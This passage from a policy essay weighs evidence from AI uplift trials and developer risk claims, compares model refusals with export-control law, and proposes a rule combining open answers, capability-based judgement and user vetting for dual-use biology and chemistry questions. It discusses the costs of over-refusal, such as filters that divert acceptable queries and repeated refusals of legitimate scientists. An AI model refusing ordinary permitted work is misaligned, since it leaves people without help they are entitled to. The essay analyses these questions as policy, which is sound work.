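The trial is still the best public evidence on the premise, because the comparison group had the open internet. It suggests that mid-2025 models did not give novices a dramatic advantage in using public knowledge, but it does not rule out a smaller, useful one. It also cannot separate the effects of the four kinds of question, because participants could ask the models for anything from a definition to a diagnosis. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether models help people obtain them.

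A later study casts doubt on one popular explanation, that novices failed because they lacked practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations for one task. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the model group had chosen suitable materials, of whom 12 succeeded. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on stage was as high as 41 per cent, not 21 per cent.

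Many of the others had failed at a step they could do entirely on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions. A new trial is therefore more likely to find more uplift, but rerunning the conversations doesn't show whether the better advice would lead to a successful experiment.

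### What developers claim for later models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models the novices used, with added safeguards before the trial had produced any results. It did so because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. The trial does not show that this was a mistake, since a company can reasonably act on a risk it cannot exclude, and 153 novices were too few to exclude this one.

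Anthropic's claims have since become stronger. It assessed that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic training, though it acknowledges that it is hard to be sure.

The expert ratings behind these judgements are mixed. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on the uplift scale, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared its help to a knowledgeable expert's, but a third gave it 0. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who did not carried the errors forward. Novices may therefore gain less than the model's test scores suggest.

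In a 16-hour exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model, according to the system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed poor judgement about which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not reached Anthropic's next risk threshold, but doubts that this kind of exercise would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

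These exercises measure plans and estimates of time saved, while Hong and colleagues measured results at the bench. Both findings can be true, because a model may greatly speed up planning without getting a beginner through the practical work. Bench trials remain rare. In July 2025 only Anthropic, of seven leading developers, had reported any trial of uplift with human participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The groups in Anthropic's trial had eight to ten people, who spent up to two days writing a plan. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers encouraged Anthropic to do more testing with people and to arrange independent risk assessments.

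### Where refusing differs from licensing

A test that works well in export law may not suit an AI model. A licensing officer who is unsure can ask a known exporter for more documents and take a month to decide. A model has to respond to a stranger at once, so the company that develops it must decide beforehand how it should handle doubtful cases.

Export controls also aim chiefly at states, while refusals aim at individuals too. The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds concerns help for "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". An exclusion that was safe enough for the Soviet Union, which had its own experts, could give such people too much help. Conversely, withholding a basic explanation from a state programme achieves almost nothing.

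The law depends heavily on punishment. Exporters must get a licence in advance, but they mostly classify their own information, and the government can penalise them later if they get it wrong. The threat of a penalty works best on people with a business to lose. Someone who misuses a model's answer may leave little evidence that investigators could find on their own, and a prosecution after an attack comes too late for the victims. A refusal can prevent the model from giving the help, but it also denies an answer to everyone whose question looks similar, whereas punishment falls mainly on people who break the law.

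A wrongful refusal does much less harm than a wrongful conviction, so a company can justify refusing on weaker evidence than a court would need to convict. That argument is less convincing when the company refuses the same scientist every day.

Exporters can find out how the rules apply to them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), only BIS decides whether the EAR cover an item. An exporter who is refused a licence can appeal within the Commerce Department. Each AI company sets its own rules about which questions its models answer, and can change them at any time. The legal protections for exporters are weaker in practice than on paper, and Erasmus MC's appeal ended without a ruling, but a user whose question triggers a classifier usually has no comparable process.

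### A combined rule

The exclusions are most convincing for material that is taught or easy to find, and least convincing for synthesis and tailored advice. A company could keep them for the first group and use a different test for the second. Such a rule would have three parts:

1. The model answers anything commonly taught or plainly published, unless the user has shown a clear intention to cause harm.
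2. It judges synthesis and tailored help by how much capability to cause serious harm the answer would add.
3. Where that addition is large, it gives the answer only to vetted users.

"Taught" can include teaching people who aren't enrolled at a university. According to UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases*, the teaching exclusion in the EAR already covers online courses available around the world, except in embargoed countries. "Plainly published" should mean that an ordinary reader could find and follow the information in a few minutes. This is narrower than the legal test, which a single thesis on an open library shelf can satisfy.

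Added capability is harder to apply. Anthropic's scale is a starting point because it measures what an answer provides beyond a simple search. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes another, which is to track how far models remove the bottlenecks in developing a weapon. An answer that gets someone past a step where most people fail adds more than one that speeds up an easy step. Experts would have to sort kinds of help this way beforehand, as they did for BioTIER, and engineers would train a classifier on their decisions. The classifier would also need to cover the whole conversation, since instructions for a synthesis can build up over several replies.

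Most of the familiar examples are easy under this rule. The model explains why a reactor needs a moderator and summarises the vaccine paper. It can conclude from two published findings that people may need a booster, because that conclusion, though new, brings nobody closer to a weapon. It diagnoses the yeast student's problem, and does the same for the biotechnology employee with the same problem, whom Anthropic's August rules might have sent to a weaker model. If a user asks for the part of a method that the authors withheld for security reasons, the paper's publication is no longer enough to justify answering, and the model has to consider what the missing part would add. A user who wants help troubleshooting work on a dangerous virus would usually need a vetted account.

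For that last group, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes a good case for vetting. The same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and the text alone doesn't show which. If a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and some gain an answer. A basic identity check costs less than two dollars per user, though the checks that matter most, such as biosafety certification, take more effort. The model's reply could also specify which check would unlock the answer, information that many refusals now leave out.

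### Objections from open science

Scientists could object that added capability is the same thing as usefulness, so the rule would restrict the research where a model is most valuable. The better a model is at fixing a difficult virology experiment, the more likely the rule is to withhold its help. The rule avoids some of this by counting only capability to cause serious harm, which leaves most of biology unrestricted. But in parts of virology and toxicology, the helpful step is also the dangerous one, and no wording of the rule could allow the help without the danger. Scientists in those fields would have to accept vetting, and the company would owe them a quick decision and published criteria.

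Vetting could also spread to more subjects, because once a company has a way to let approved scientists through, putting another subject behind the check seems to take little extra work. Wybitul estimates that even a badly designed system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. Like Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 sessions without a fallback, that average hides how unevenly the burden falls, because a virologist might meet the check all day. Verification also ties people's names to their research questions, and some certificates are not available in every country. Wybitul suggests privacy-preserving logs and temporary manual approval for people who cannot get the usual documents. Those measures would help, but a company should also have to report refusal rates separately for each field it restricts, so that outsiders can see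 whether the check is spreading.

The evidence of harm is also thin. The only large laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, found no significant benefit from using the models, so a critic could ask why scientists should give up anything. The result counts against restricting broad subjects because of benchmark scores. It is a much weaker argument against a narrow restriction on the most dangerous help, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success and the models have improved since. Given that uncertainty, each restriction should lapse unless new testing supports it.

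### Objections from the side of caution

People worried about biological weapons would probably object to the first part of the rule. Some published papers contain methods that BioTIER's experts would keep from the public, and a model that answers anything plainly published might explain them to anyone. The narrow definition of "plainly published" removes much of this danger, since it excludes specialist methods that a novice could not find and follow in minutes. Helping a user carry out such a method is tailored advice in any case. A company may still think a few easily found papers are too dangerous to discuss in detail. It could decline detailed questions on the whole subject, as the Energy Department advises its staff to do, but some harmless questions would then go unanswered.

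More seriously, nobody can yet measure added capability well. Three chemists tested Mythos 5.1 and disagreed about whether it was as good as an expert or no use at all. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models. In June 2026 Anthropic tried something close to restricting whole subjects, which a cautious company might prefer to do until the measurements improve. Two months later it judged most of what the filter had been diverting to be acceptable. A safety margin around the most dangerous kinds of help seems reasonable, provided the company says how large it is and narrows it when the classifier improves.

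Vetting can confirm that someone works at a vaccine institute but not what they intend to do, and Marshall and colleagues warn that users may share their credentials. BioTIER closes its top tier even to verified scientists because the material could contribute to a catastrophe, and the combined rule needs the same exception. A university post should be enough for help with a difficult experiment, but not for help that would mainly be used to cause mass casualties.
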